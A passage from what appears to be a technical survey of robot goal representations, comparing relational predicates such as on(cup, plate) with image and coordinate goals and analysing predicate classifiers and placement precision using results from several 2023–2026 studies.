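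A second experiment tested one trained GS-HER policy on seven queries in a task with one cube. It beat the full-state policy at putting the cube at a point in the air (99% against 65%) and at moving the gripper to a given position (98% against 78%). When the query marked both the cube's position and its rotation, it did worse (29% against 52%). Every state that matches the full reference state also matches the cube's position and rotation, so this goal can't be harder to reach in principle, but a learned policy can still be worse at reaching it. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few suitable examples, or that training on many queries at once may cause interference.

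GS-HER selects coordinates rather than relations between objects, so its goals ignore different changes than relational goals do. If somebody slides the plate ten centimetres with the cup still on it, on(cup, plate) is still true, but a query that marks the cup's position is no longer satisfied. A designer could add the cup's position relative to the plate as an extra variable for queries to mark, but would have to think of it beforehand. The robot in these experiments also read exact numbers from a simulator instead of using a camera, so the results don't show how well it would do if it had to perceive the marked variables.

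### Four goal formats for one robot

Hamm (2026), in *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, a master's thesis from RWTH Aachen, compares goal formats directly. A simulated arm works at a table with a drawer, a small block and a large cylinder. It sees the scene through CLIP, a pretrained pair of networks that turn pictures and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The policy received its goal in one of four forms:

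- a picture of the finished scene, encoded by CLIP
- a sentence, also encoded by CLIP
- a predicate vector, which is a list of 9 to 12 ones and zeros that give the truth value of predicates such as drawer_closed
- a position grid of 700 cells, with one cell filled for each of the block, the cylinder and the drawer handle.

Hamm first trained the policy on encoded pictures. For the other three formats, the part of the network that processes the scene and the action stayed frozen, and only the part that reads the goal received further training. This keeps the comparison tidy, since the goal format is the only thing that differs. An earlier method that works directly on the pixels of the scene and the goal image served as the outside baseline. When the robot received one goal for the whole task, the success rates in percent were:

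| Task | Raw image | CLIP image | Sentence | Predicate vector | Position grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Put the block on top of the drawer | 60 | 45 | 38 | 8 | 20 |
| Move the block from inside the drawer to the top, then close the drawer | 100 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| Push the cylinder to a given area, then open the drawer | 60 | 95 | 43 | 15 | 10 |
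| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder to a given area | 60 | 90 | 68 | 72 | 50 |

Images scored highest overall, averaging 76% for raw images and 73% for CLIP images. Sentences averaged 48%, the position grid 37% and predicate vectors 35%. Predicates did well on closing the drawer, where one yes-or-no fact describes the whole goal, and on closing it before pushing the cylinder. They did much worse when the robot had to place the block precisely, and on the other two tasks that combine skills.

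Success rates with predicates were much closer to those with sentences when the robot attempted one skill at a time from a correct starting position. In this setting, the two policies that Hamm used throughout the experiments succeeded 76% and 72% of the time with predicate vectors, and 81% and 82% with sentences. When skills were split further into approaching an object and manipulating it, the rates were 83% and 81% with predicates, and 86% for both policies with sentences.

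Giving a sequence of goals, one for each skill, also helped predicates on whole tasks, raising their average from 35% to 52%. The average for sentences rose from 48% to 58%, but that for CLIP images fell from 73% to 54%, leaving images only slightly ahead of predicates. However, someone who can supply an image would just give the final one, which works better than any of the other formats in any arrangement.

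The gap between sentences and predicates can't be due to irrelevant detail, because Hamm generated both from the same facts, so they describe the same goal set and ignore the same changes. The thesis attributes the gap to the encoding, particularly to how well CLIP's text encoding combines several facts. The frozen network may also have put predicates at a disadvantage, because it had learned to work with CLIP images, and CLIP encodes sentences as the same kind of vector as images, while predicate vectors are a different kind. Training the whole policy from scratch raised success with sentences on whole-task goals from 45% to 56%, but Hamm didn't repeat that test with predicates.

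The predicate goals in this study were also less selective than on(cup, plate). Each whole-task goal listed every predicate that was true at the end, including facts that had never changed. The goal for closing the drawer also stated that the block was on top of the drawer and the cylinder was in a particular quarter of the table, though the simulator scored only the drawer. Because the goals included this irrelevant detail, the low scores for predicates don't show how a short list of wanted relations would have done. The predicates also have the objects built in. For example, on_drawer always refers to the small block, so the policy never had to apply one relation to different pairs of objects.

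Hamm acknowledges that the numbers are uncertain. They come from one simulated domain, two trained policies and about ten attempts per task for each policy. If a robot succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Each policy's score comes from its best saved version, and success on a task changed by about 15 percentage points on average from one saved version to the next. The frozen CLIP encoder was poor at matching the simulator's pictures to their own descriptions, which probably lowered the scores for sentence goals and may have lowered them for every format. The overall lead of images is large enough to take seriously, unlike a difference such as 60% against 80% on one task.

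Scoring also caused problems. Hamm watched 50 attempts by one policy with sentence goals and found 21 failures. In five of them, the robot had reached the state that the sentence described, but the simulator's geometric test was stricter than the sentence and rejected the result.

### Experiments that alter irrelevant detail

Neither study directly tests whether relational goals ignore irrelevant detail. Vélez García and colleagues changed what the goal required, which shows the harm of putting nuisance variables into a goal, but their comparison included neither images nor relations. Hamm compared images with predicates but never altered the irrelevant parts of the scene. Hamm's thesis gives irrelevant visual detail as a reason to avoid goal images, yet its goal images showed the same table from the same camera under the same light as the test. Because these images were nearly ideal, their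 lead over predicates doesn't count against the claim that image goals suffer when such details change.

A direct test would alter irrelevant detail and compare a target image with a relational goal. No published experiment appears to have done this. The nearest is in *RT-Sketch*, which compared photographs with hand-drawn sketches as goals for a physical robot. In 15 trials, the robot had to move one object near another after the researchers had added five to nine distracting objects to the scene. The sketches left out everything that didn't matter to the task. These are the results with and without the extra objects:

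| Goal | Placement error, plain scene | Placement error, extra objects | Excessive retrying, plain scene | Excessive retrying, extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 3.49 pixels | 4.78 pixels | 6% | 13% |
| Photograph | 3.89 pixels | 7.95 pixels | 33% | 67% |

The extra objects added about 4.1 pixels of error when the goal was a photograph and 1.3 when it was a sketch. With photographs, the robot often kept picking up the wrong object and putting it down again. This supports the idea that leaving irrelevant detail out of a goal makes the robot less likely to be misled by that detail. But 15 trials is a small sample, and a sketch isn't a relational goal because it still shows roughly where everything should go.

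The researchers didn't test their language-guided policy with the extra objects. In scenes without them, it retried excessively in 6% of trials for one skill and in none for the other five. The photograph policy did so in 7% to 40% of trials, depending on the skill, which *RT-Sketch* attributes to putting too much weight on matching every pixel. A sentence such as "move the apple near the orange" is close to a relational goal, so these results weakly favour relations.

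Berg and colleagues changed an irrelevant detail, the background colour, in two block-stacking tasks. Their planner, which predicts answers to questions, raised success from 62% to 72% in one task and from 50% to 70% in the other. A planner that predicts future images lowered success to 28% in the first task and left it at 50% in the second. This shows that predicting images can make a planner fragile even when its goal ignores the background, but it doesn't compare goal formats, because both planners pursued the same questions and desired answers.

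*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) also compares goal formats. It covers three ways of telling a robot which object to go for: a code number, a picture of the object, and a mask that marks the object's place in the camera image. It tests each format on familiar and unfamiliar target objects but doesn't vary irrelevant detail, so it doesn't show whether any of the formats ignores such detail.

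A simple experiment on the user's table could settle the question. Researchers would train one policy to accept both kinds of goal, photograph the finished table with the lamp on the left, and then test the robot with the lamp on the right. As a control, they would also test it with a new photograph that shows the lamp on the right. If the robot does badly even in the control, it is struggling with the unfamiliar scene, and a relational goal may not help. If it does badly only with the old photograph, the cause is the mismatch between the photograph and the scene, which on(cup, plate) would avoid. The researchers should also record whether the robot touches the lamp, because a robot that places the cup correctly and then drags the lamp across to match the photograph would pass a test based only on the cup's position.

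## Deciding from a camera whether a relation holds

The goal on(cup, plate) doesn't depend on the lamp or the lighting, but the robot can't directly observe whether it is true. It relies on a predicate classifier, which turns sensor data into a yes or a no. The robot stops when the output is yes, so how reliably it achieves a relational goal depends on the classifier's accuracy.

If the robot wrongly judges from the camera image that the cup is on the plate, it stops with the task unfinished. If it wrongly judges that the cup is off the plate, it picks the cup up and tries again, which wastes time and risks a spill.

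How much to trust a yes from the classifier also depends on how often the robot's attempts succeed. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of correct placements and 10% of incorrect ones. If the robot places the cup correctly in 70% of attempts, then 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.03), or 96%, of the yes answers are right. If it succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the figure falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.09), or 51%, with the same classifier.

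### Rules, networks and questions

The oldest kind of classifier is a geometric rule, which works on estimated positions. A simple rule for on(cup, plate) has two conditions:

√((x_c − x_p)² + (y_c − y_p)²) < r

|b_c − t_p| < ε

The first condition is that the centre of the cup's base, seen from above, lies within the plate's radius r. The second is that the height of the base, b_c, differs from the height of the plate's upper surface, t_p, by less than a tolerance ε, such as 1 centimetre. Anybody can read the rule and work out why it gave a particular answer. But the positions are estimated from camera images, and errors in them can make its answer wrong. If the cup's centre is half a centimetre inside the boundary and the estimate's error in that direction has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the first condition gives the right answer only 69% of the time.

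A trained network learns the boundary from labelled examples instead. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the robot compares with a threshold such as 0.5. RD-GNN's relation classifier works this way. A network can learn relations that are awkward to write as formulas, but its answers are hard to predict in situations the examples didn't cover. For instance, a network trained without examples of a cup leaning on a rim might give either answer.

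Vision-language models don't need to be trained for each predicate. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to turn a grounded predicate such as holding(bowl) into a question, "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and sends it to the model with the current camera image. This works for any predicate that someone can phrase as a question. However, nobody can inspect how the model interprets the words, and its interpretation may differ from what the user means or how the benchmark defines them. Some of the failures that Hamm inspected came from such a mismatch, between a sentence and a stricter geometric test.

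### Napkins, rims and cameras

Suppose the user's napkin is lying on the plate and the robot sets the cup on top of it. Under the geometric rule, with its 1-centimetre tolerance, the cup counts as on the plate if the napkin is flat and 4 millimetres thick, but not if it is folded to 15 millimetres. A definition in words can settle the question without measuring the napkin. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent predicates and define them. The model's definition of `stacked_on` for a simulated kitchen requires direct contact "with no other object between them", so the cup on the napkin is not on the plate. A human expert's definition for one of the paper's real robots requires only that the object be on top of the plate, which leaves the question open. Most users would probably accept the napkin if they wanted the cup off the table, and object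 if they wanted to see the plate's pattern.

A cup straddling the rim is harder to classify, because parts of the definition that normally agree can give different results. Suppose the plate has a radius of 12 centimetres, the cup's base has a radius of 4, and their centres are 11 centimetres apart. The cup counts as on the plate if only its centre must be over the plate, but not if its whole base must be, since that requires the centres to be within 8 centimetres of each other. If the cup has tipped so that one edge rests on the table, the plate supports only part of its weight. Tightening the rule to exclude such cases also excludes some upright cups near the edge, so the designer has to decide whether it is worse to accept a tipped cup or reject an upright one.

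No physical fact like support determines whether one object is "next to" another. A plate and a lamp 15 centimetres apart may count as next to each other on an empty table, but not if a napkin lies between them. A rule based on distance alone gives the same answer in both scenes.

"Behind", like RD-GNN's "left", depends on where the camera is. Suppose the lamp is directly behind the plate and 30 centimetres farther from the camera. If a distant camera circles the plate by an angle θ while the objects stay still, the lamp's extra distance becomes about 30 cos θ centimetres. At 60 degrees it is 15 centimetres. At 90 degrees it is zero and the lamp is beside the plate, and at 180 degrees the lamp is in front. Under a rule that requires at least 10 centimetres of extra distance, the lamp stops counting as behind the plate at about 71 degrees.

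The designer can avoid this by defining "behind" relative to the table, for example as "closer to the wall". A geometric rule can then correct for the camera's position if the robot knows it. A vision-language model that receives a single picture must be given the wall's location or infer it. No published test appears to measure how often classifiers change their answer about "behind" as the camera moves.

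### Yes-or-no questions in ViPlan

Merler and colleagues tested whether answers from vision-language models are good enough to plan with. In their checking method, the model only answers yes-or-no questions and a symbolic planner chooses the actions:

1. The model answers a question about every grounded predicate, which gives the planner a starting state.
2. The planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
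3. Before each action, the model checks the action's preconditions. Afterwards, it checks the effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the planner expects, the model goes through all the predicates again and the planner makes a new plan.

The alternative is direct planning, in which the model sees the image, the goal and a list of actions, and picks the actions itself. Merler and colleagues ran four variants of each method with five open models, chosen from 21. They used 75 block-stacking tasks and 75 simulated household tasks, such as sorting books and locking windows.

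Checking solved 46% of the block tasks, compared with 9% for direct planning. On the household tasks, checking solved only 5%, while direct planning solved 34%. A planner with the simulator's full record of the scene could solve every household task. Checking did poorly there even though the simulator supplied the truth values of predicates that were out of view.

When given blank images, one model planning directly still solved 24% of the household tasks, as many as with real images, but its success on blocks fell from 16% to 4%. The model could apparently solve the household tasks using the text it received and general knowledge of how people tidy up, neither of which reveals where a red block is. Direct planning's household results therefore don't show that it interprets household images better.

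The accuracy of the individual answers explains more. These are the household figures for three of the models, in percent, with ranges covering the three levels of difficulty.

| Predicate | GPT-5.2 | Gemma-3 27B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86–98 | 80–87 | 66–86 |
| on top of | 84–94 | 92–94 | 54–64 |
| inside | 67–94 | 80–95 | 56–78 |
| next to | 52–73 | 52–63 | 29–32 |
| open | 53–59 | 38–54 | 40–74 |
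| reachable | 42–63 | 50–55 | 60–68 |

All three models find "on top of" much easier than "next to", as the hard cases above would suggest. InternVL scores 29 to 32% on "next to", which is worse than chance. A model that couldn't see the images would do no worse than chance on a balanced set of questions, so InternVL probably favours one answer or draws the boundary in a different place from the simulator. It scored 89 to 98% on `on` and 100% on left and right in the block tasks, where it wrote out its reasoning first. Those scenes are far simpler, with coloured blocks in columns that always run from left to right across the picture.

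The table isn't a fair ranking of the models. Each model's answers affect what the robot does next, which in turn affects the scenes and questions that follow. Raw accuracy also depends on how many of the correct answers were yes.

A single wrong answer can keep the robot from finishing its task. In one household task, the model judged an open window to be closed, so the planner told the robot to open it. The simulator rejected the action, but such an error can persist and make the robot repeat the same attempt. In a block task, the model failed to see that an orange block was on top of its column. The planner then ruled out a necessary move, and the task ended without a plan. Neither reminding the model of the failed attempt nor asking it to reason before answering changed the success rates much.

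### What SYMBOLIZER's higher scores show

*SYMBOLIZER* reports much better results on the same benchmark. It has the model list the objects and then the relations among them, in a fixed format and with a few worked examples, instead of asking about one predicate at a time. Using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a low-cost model, it solved 100% of the simple and medium block tasks and 76% of the hard ones. With the same model, ViPlan's checking method solved 80% of the simple tasks, 20% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Some of this gain may come from planning, because SYMBOLIZER searches through simulator-generated states instead of using written action descriptions.

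SYMBOLIZER solved 92%, 88% and 40% of the household tasks at the three levels, but it received the household states as text, so these tasks did not test whether it can judge relations from a camera. In separate tests on pictures, three models identified relations in photographs of real blocks with F1 scores between 0.88 and 1.00. In pictures of a simulated kitchen, where the objects are smaller and more varied, the scores were between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper's view that vision-language models are already good at identifying relations is therefore better supported for blocks than for kitchens.

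### Colour and shadow in SkillWrapper

In *SkillWrapper*'s experiments on physical robots, GPT-5 judged from camera images whether the invented predicates held, and the researchers checked its answers by hand. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right for every object the predicate could apply to. Accuracy was 86.7% for a Franka arm working with a plate, a mug and a sponge, and 98.5% for a two-armed Kuka robot that spread peanut butter on bread.

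The first average conceals a sharp split. Four of the Franka's six predicates had an accuracy of 100%, and the other two, `gripper_empty` and `holding`, had 60%:

(4 × 100 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 86.7

Those two predicates caused all of the Franka's planning failures. Yang and colleagues traced the errors to one object, the sponge, which was probably too close in colour to the background.

On the Kuka, the least accurate predicate was whether the knife had peanut butter on it, at 88.3%. Errors on this predicate caused most of the planning failures, and Yang and colleagues suspect the lighting. Their separate lighting test supports this only in part. When heavy shadows fell on the objects, accuracy on the peanut-butter predicate stayed at 100%, but it fell to 73.3% for whether the knife was in a container and to 80% for whether the right gripper was empty. In better light, all twelve predicates were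 at 100%. The figures are rough because each condition had five scenes, but the shadows clearly reduced accuracy on some predicates.

A goal that contains `gripper_empty` ignores shadows and the colour of the table, but both can come back in through the classifier.

### From single answers to whole plans

An accuracy that sounds high for one answer can be low for a plan. If a plan depends on n checks, each correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

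P(all correct) = pⁿ

Twelve checks at 95% are all correct 0.95¹², or 54%, of the time. A ViPlan household episode can require up to 120 answers. At 95% each, all 120 would be correct about 0.2% of the time, and at 99% each, 30% of the time. To get through 120 checks without an error in nine episodes out of ten, the classifier would need an accuracy of about 99.9% per answer. (Not every error ruins a plan, so these figures are pessimistic about success. A robot that wrongly believes the napkin is next to the lamp can still deliver the cup.)

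Real errors aren't independent, because many answers depend on the same picture and the same object. The Franka's two weak predicates were almost always wrong in the same cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), but both were right in nearly 60%. Correlation helps in this respect because it concentrates the errors in fewer scenes.

It also makes the errors harder to catch. If the classifier had wrongly reported an empty gripper but correctly reported that the gripper was holding the sponge, the robot could have detected the contradiction. When both answers are wrong, they don't contradict each other. Asking again doesn't help much either if the cause of the error is still in the image. Merler and colleagues set their models to always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating a question about an unchanged image adds no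 information.

### Tests of current models

The newest model in ViPlan is from December 2025, and models have improved considerably since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. Of these questions, 108 are about space and position, including whether one thing is inside, behind or stacked on another.

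The main score is relevant to long plans because it rewards consistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every variant correctly all four times it is asked. On the spatial groups, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%, Gemini 4 Neon 86% and Claude Fable 5.2 74%. There are only 27 such groups, so the margins of error are wide. The questions are also harder than a typical household check, since the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they don't show a robot's view of a table. Still, the best current models evidently get most simple spatial questions right every time, which ViPlan's models did not.

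Visual perception remains the main weakness, accounting for about 73% of the wrong answers. The largest single cause was misjudging a position, direction or path. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved something partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise reports consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

Kelly and colleagues also measured how errors cluster. A model's failure on one question was only a weak sign that it would fail the close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of all the groups, not far above the 77.4% expected if its errors on the four variants were independent. But different models tended to fail the same question. In one spatial group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and hardly any failed the other three.

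For a robot, this suggests that asking a second model about the same picture is a poor check, and that using a somewhat different picture is a better one. This inference is tentative because the variants in the exam were new questions with altered names or layouts, not new views of one scene.

### Looking again

A robot can move its camera to get a better view of whether a relation holds. Choosing where to look to answer a question is called active perception. For example, a view from above can show whether a cup is on a plate or just in front of it.

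Yang and colleagues compared two camera positions for each robot. On the Franka, all six predicates were 100% accurate from the closer position. From the farther one, accuracy fell to 80% for `gripper_empty` and `holding` and to 90% for the predicate for a full mug. On the Kuka, the position hardly affected accuracy. The researchers chose the positions, so the results show that a good view can help, but not whether a robot can find one on its own.

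The gain from several views depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose the robot takes three views for each check and goes with the majority. If each view is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

and twelve checks are all correct 92% of the time instead of 54%. Now suppose that, of the 5% error rate, 4 percentage points come from causes that affect every view, such as a sponge the colour of the table. The majority is then right about 96% of the time, and the figure for twelve checks rises only to 61%. The robot would do better to change whatever causes the shared error, for instance by holding the sponge against a different background or turning on a light.

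Combining votes from different camera positions also assumes that the relation means the same thing from each position. This is true of "on", but if "behind" means behind from the camera's viewpoint, the views can disagree and all be correct.

Retrying without looking at the scene again is riskier. *SYMBOLIZER* examines an earlier system, ViLaIn, which sends a planner's error messages back to the language model so that it can correct its description of the problem. In one simulated block world, two rounds of correction lowered the F1 score of the goals from 1.00 to 0.86. The paper attributes the drop to corrections that favour a description the planner can solve over one that matches the scene.

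More reasoning also does little to make up for a poor view. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

A robot can check some relations without a camera. How far a gripper's fingers have closed usually shows whether it is holding a sponge, whatever the sponge's colour, and measuring this would have addressed the two predicates that caused problems for the Franka. For relations that do need a camera, more precise wording may help. In *SkillWrapper*, plans that used the system's own predicates succeeded more often on the Franka than plans that used a human expert's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret definitions better if it wrote them itself. Its definitions also describe what should be visible, such as a gripper "visually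 grasping" an object, which may matter just as much.

To decide when another look is worth the time, the robot needs an estimate of how likely the classifier's answer is to be correct. The formal section of *SYMBOLIZER* gives each grounded predicate a probability and counts the goal as reached only when its predicates are likely enough to be true. With a threshold of 95%, a robot that gave on(cup, plate) a probability of 0.7 would move its camera before stopping. The working system doesn't do this yet and treats every answer as certain.

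## Exact placement and other geometry that relations leave out

Even with a perfect predicate classifier, a robot could put the user's cup in the wrong place, because on(cup, plate) doesn't specify where on the plate the cup should go. Relations also omit sizes and distances, which can determine whether the robot can carry out its plan.

### One position in 64

If the cup's whole base (radius 4 centimetres) must rest on the flat plate (radius 12), the cup's centre can lie anywhere within 8 centimetres of the plate's centre. If the user wants the cup within 1 centimetre of a particular spot, and the robot picks a valid position at random, its chance of satisfying her is the ratio of the two areas:

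(π × 1²) / (π × 8²) = 1/64

This assumes that her spot is at least 1 centimetre from the edge of the disc, which has a radius of 8 centimetres. The chance is lower closer to the edge. If she wants the cup in the exact centre, a random placement misses by 5.3 centimetres on average.

A looser definition of "on" makes the chance smaller. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), a study of how instruction wording affects robot policies, counts an object as on top of another if the lower one holds it up and its centre is above the lower one, give or take 1 centimetre. A cup that overhangs the plate's rim still counts as on the plate if it doesn't tip. Its centre can therefore be up to about 12 centimetres from the plate's centre, which lowers the chance to 1 in 144.

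A correct placement is even less likely if the handle must also point the right way. In one test, Vélez García and colleagues accepted a cube's rotation if it was within about 20 degrees of the target. By that standard, a random handle direction is right one ninth of the time (40/360), so the robot gets both position and handle direction right in 1 of 576 placements (64 × 9).

These figures measure how much the relation leaves open, not how often a robot fails, because real robots don't choose positions uniformly at random. A robot that always aims for the middle of the plate will satisfy nearly everyone who wants the cup there, but no one who wants it to one side to leave room for a biscuit. Predicates may have done badly on Hamm's block-placing tasks partly because they lacked precision.

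### Books, vases and cups

Batra and colleagues point out that some objects need more precise placement than others. For example, a book may be fine anywhere on a table, but a flower has to go into a narrow vase. They therefore suggest giving each object its own error threshold and reporting the share of objects that fall within it, instead of averaging the errors.

The relation on(book, table) leaves out the book's exact position, but that position doesn't matter. The relation in(flower, vase) leaves out very little, because the vase restricts where the stem can go. If the opening has a radius of 1.5 centimetres and the stem a radius of 0.25, the stem's centre must be within 1.25 centimetres of the middle of the opening. A random valid position is then within 1 centimetre of the middle 64% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the cup. Batra and colleagues similarly point out that nobody needs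 to specify a key's orientation in a lock, because the key only fits one way.

Leaving out exact geometry matters when a relation allows many placements and the user would accept only a small fraction of them. Examples include a cup on a plate, a fork beside a plate, and a picture on a wall, since on(picture, wall) is true even if the picture hangs crooked.

In the vase example, by contrast, the relation accurately describes what the user wants, but the robot can't easily use it to find the few positions that work. The robot needs a precise pose to aim for, even though the user doesn't have to state one.

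### Finer predicates and tolerances

One remedy is to add finer predicates, such as centred(cup, plate) or handle_right(cup). They keep the goal readable, but somebody has to define each one and the robot has to recognise it from camera images. Narrowing the cup's position to a sixty-fourth of the disc takes at least six yes-or-no facts, since 2⁶ = 64, and fixing the handle as well takes at least ten. Each fact also adds a boundary where the classifier can make mistakes.

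Another remedy is to put numbers inside the predicates. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), which trains robots on simulated data, "next to" requires a gap of 0 to 5 centimetres between the objects, seen from above. The reference object must also stay within 15 centimetres of where it started, so the robot can't succeed by pushing it across the table. *DeCoNav-Act* (2026), a benchmark for teams of robots, requires the whole object to lie inside the target region when the task is to make it fit. *γ-Scape* (2026), a simulated world for mobile robots, lets a designer define a box that must contain every part of the object, with a default margin of 2 centimetres.

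A tolerance can make the test stricter than the instruction. In one task in *GeoMind* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding, the robot must put a cube in a target region in front of a blue plate. The evaluator requires the cube to be less than 9 centimetres from a single target point, so a cube that is plainly in front of the plate but 10 centimetres from that point fails.

The choice of threshold can also distort comparisons between robots. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, warn that two policies may do a task equally successfully but in different ways, and get different success rates because of where the benchmark drew the line. Their tool reports how far each attempt was from the line. It writes a requirement as a quantity that must not be negative. For a cup that must land within 1 centimetre of its spot, this could be

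ρ = 1 − d

where d is the error in centimetres. A cup 0.4 centimetres off scores 0.6, and a cup 1.2 centimetres off scores −0.2. If several requirements must hold together, the overall score is the lowest of the individual scores. Somebody has to put centimetres and degrees on a common scale first, for example by dividing each margin by its tolerance. With a tolerance of 20 degrees, a handle that is 30 degrees off scores (20 − 30)/20 = −0.5, and so does the whole placement, however well the robot positioned the cup.

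Because such a score changes with every millimetre, it also gives a planner the measure of progress that bare predicates lack.

A relational goal can include tolerances on placement and still leave out irrelevant detail. Batra and colleagues suggest a predicate that limits the pose of a cup relative to its saucer and leaves everything else on the table unconstrained. The user has to supply the numbers, however, and she may never have thought about them. Software could measure them in a photograph of her table and discard the rest of the picture.

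A planner can use such numbers directly. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, planning towards a target pose worked about as well as planning towards a scan of the finished scene, as long as the robot's encoding of the current scene supplied everything the pose left out.

### Learning where people put things

If the user doesn't want to supply numbers, a learned model can choose a natural placement that satisfies the relation. *GALA* (2026) trains a language model to do this for objects in a room. The model takes the sizes and shapes of the objects already there and an instruction such as "place the table against the west wall", which may also relate the table to the sofa and the wardrobe. It outputs a complete pose for the new object, with three numbers for position and three for orientation.

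He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement*, learn placements from demonstrations. Their system, TAX-DPD, works in three stages:

1. A network proposes a possible location for the object from every point in the scene and gives each proposal a weight. The system draws one of them at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. A second network starts from random noise and refines it into a set of points that shows where each part of the object should end up.
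3. For a rigid object, an alignment procedure finds the single movement that best carries the object onto those points.

The first stage lets the system represent several separate answers, such as the different pegs of a mug rack or different directions for the handle. If half the demonstrators point the handle left and half point it right, a network that predicts the average may point it straight ahead, which none of them did.

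He and colleagues report that TAX-DPD achieves millimetre-level precision on a real industrial insertion task, so a learned model can meet narrow tolerances. But TAX-DPD takes no relation as input. It learns the task from demonstrations, and a user who wanted a new relation would have to provide new demonstrations.

Learned placements also reflect what most people do. If 70% of the people in the training data point the handle to the right, a model that reproduces their habits will satisfy a left-handed user about 30% of the time. It can do better only if she gives it information about herself, such as a correction or an example of her own table.

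### SG-Bot and imagined scenes

The systems above choose a pose for one object at a time. An earlier approach was to turn the whole scene graph into a detailed scene. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *SG-Bot*, did this for tabletops, in the following steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects on the table, and a depth camera records the visible part of each one's shape.
2. The system builds a goal graph with six relations: left, right, front, behind, standing on and close by. The relations come from the user or from built-in rules, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate.
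3. A generative model, trained on example tables, turns the graph into an imagined scene with a shape and a position for every object.
4. The system compares each real object with its imagined counterpart and calculates the movement that would line them up.
5. The robot moves the objects one by one, postponing any whose destination is still occupied.

The third step supplies the geometry that the graph leaves out. Zhai and colleagues tested the method on 90 simulated scenes, giving every method perfect outlines of the objects and leaving out errors in the robot's movements. Their method placed objects an average of 4.6 centimetres and 0.09 radians (about 5 degrees) from their placement in a reference scene. Two earlier methods, StructFormer and Socratic Models, had average position errors of 11.2 and 13.4 centimetres.

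Success depended on how much the box around each object overlapped with its box in the reference scene, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. SG-Bot reached an overlap of at least 0.25 in 53.9% of cases, compared with 43.7% for Socratic Models. At the stricter threshold of 0.50, SG-Bot did slightly worse, with 34.2% compared with 36.6%.

For a box 8 centimetres wide, about the size of the cup, a sideways shift of d centimetres gives an overlap of

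(8 − d) / (8 + d)

A shift of 4.6 centimetres gives 0.27, which just passes the looser test and clearly fails the stricter one. A shift of 1 centimetre, the most the user would accept, gives 0.78. SG-Bot's average error is therefore much too large for her, though it may be small enough for a fork that only has to lie somewhere to the left of a plate.

These scores probably understate how often SG-Bot satisfied the goal graph. Many arrangements fit the same graph, but the test compared each result with only one of them, so a result that satisfied the graph could still fail. Zhai and colleagues also ran five rounds on a physical robot with unfamiliar objects and report similar performance, but they give no success rate.

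SG-Bot generates a scene from the graph, adding an exact position and shape for every object. If the napkin in that scene is 3 centimetres from its present place, the robot tries to move it there, even though both positions satisfy the graph. The generator is also partly random, so the same graph can produce different scenes, and the robot works towards whichever one is generated.

Shapes matter because the robot has to match real objects to imagined ones. When Zhai and colleagues stopped giving the generator the observed shapes, success at the looser threshold fell from 53.9% to 46.3%. The goal leaves out the arm's pose, the lighting and the background because the imagined scene contains only objects. The built-in rules can also do more than the user wants. They treat unusual objects as obstacles for the robot to remove, and a lamp on a dinner table might well count as unusual.

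### SAGE and pictures made from graphs

*SAGE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns goal graphs into pictures so it can use a policy that takes images as goals. A vision-language model first describes the scene as a graph with five relations: Above, On, In, Grasp and Next To. A language model then writes a chain of graphs that leads to the finished task, changing exactly one relation at each step.

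For each step, the system makes a picture of the next graph. Simple linear formulas, fitted to demonstrations, predict where the boxes around the objects should be. One image editor takes the current camera picture and erases the objects that have to move. A second editor pastes them into their new places, using pictures from a library of demonstrations. The policy acts until its actions stop changing much, then the system moves on to the next graph.

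Li and colleagues tested SAGE on a physical robot with four kinds of task. "Unseen" tasks required the steps in an order that was not in the training data. These are the numbers of successful trials on unseen tasks:

| Task | SAGE | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 25 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Put three fruits in a box | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Grill vegetables and move them to a pan | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
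| Store blocks in a drawer | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

SAGE succeeded in 93 of 120 trials (77.5%). The other two policies received language commands. Picture quality was crucial. When Li and colleagues replaced their editing method with each of four others and trained a new policy for each, the robot completed no unseen tasks.

The experiment doesn't show that a policy needs pictures. SAGE also used the chain of graphs to break each task into short steps, and Li and colleagues didn't test a policy that received those graphs directly. The unseen tasks also used familiar objects in familiar places, which made placement easy to compute with the simple formulas.

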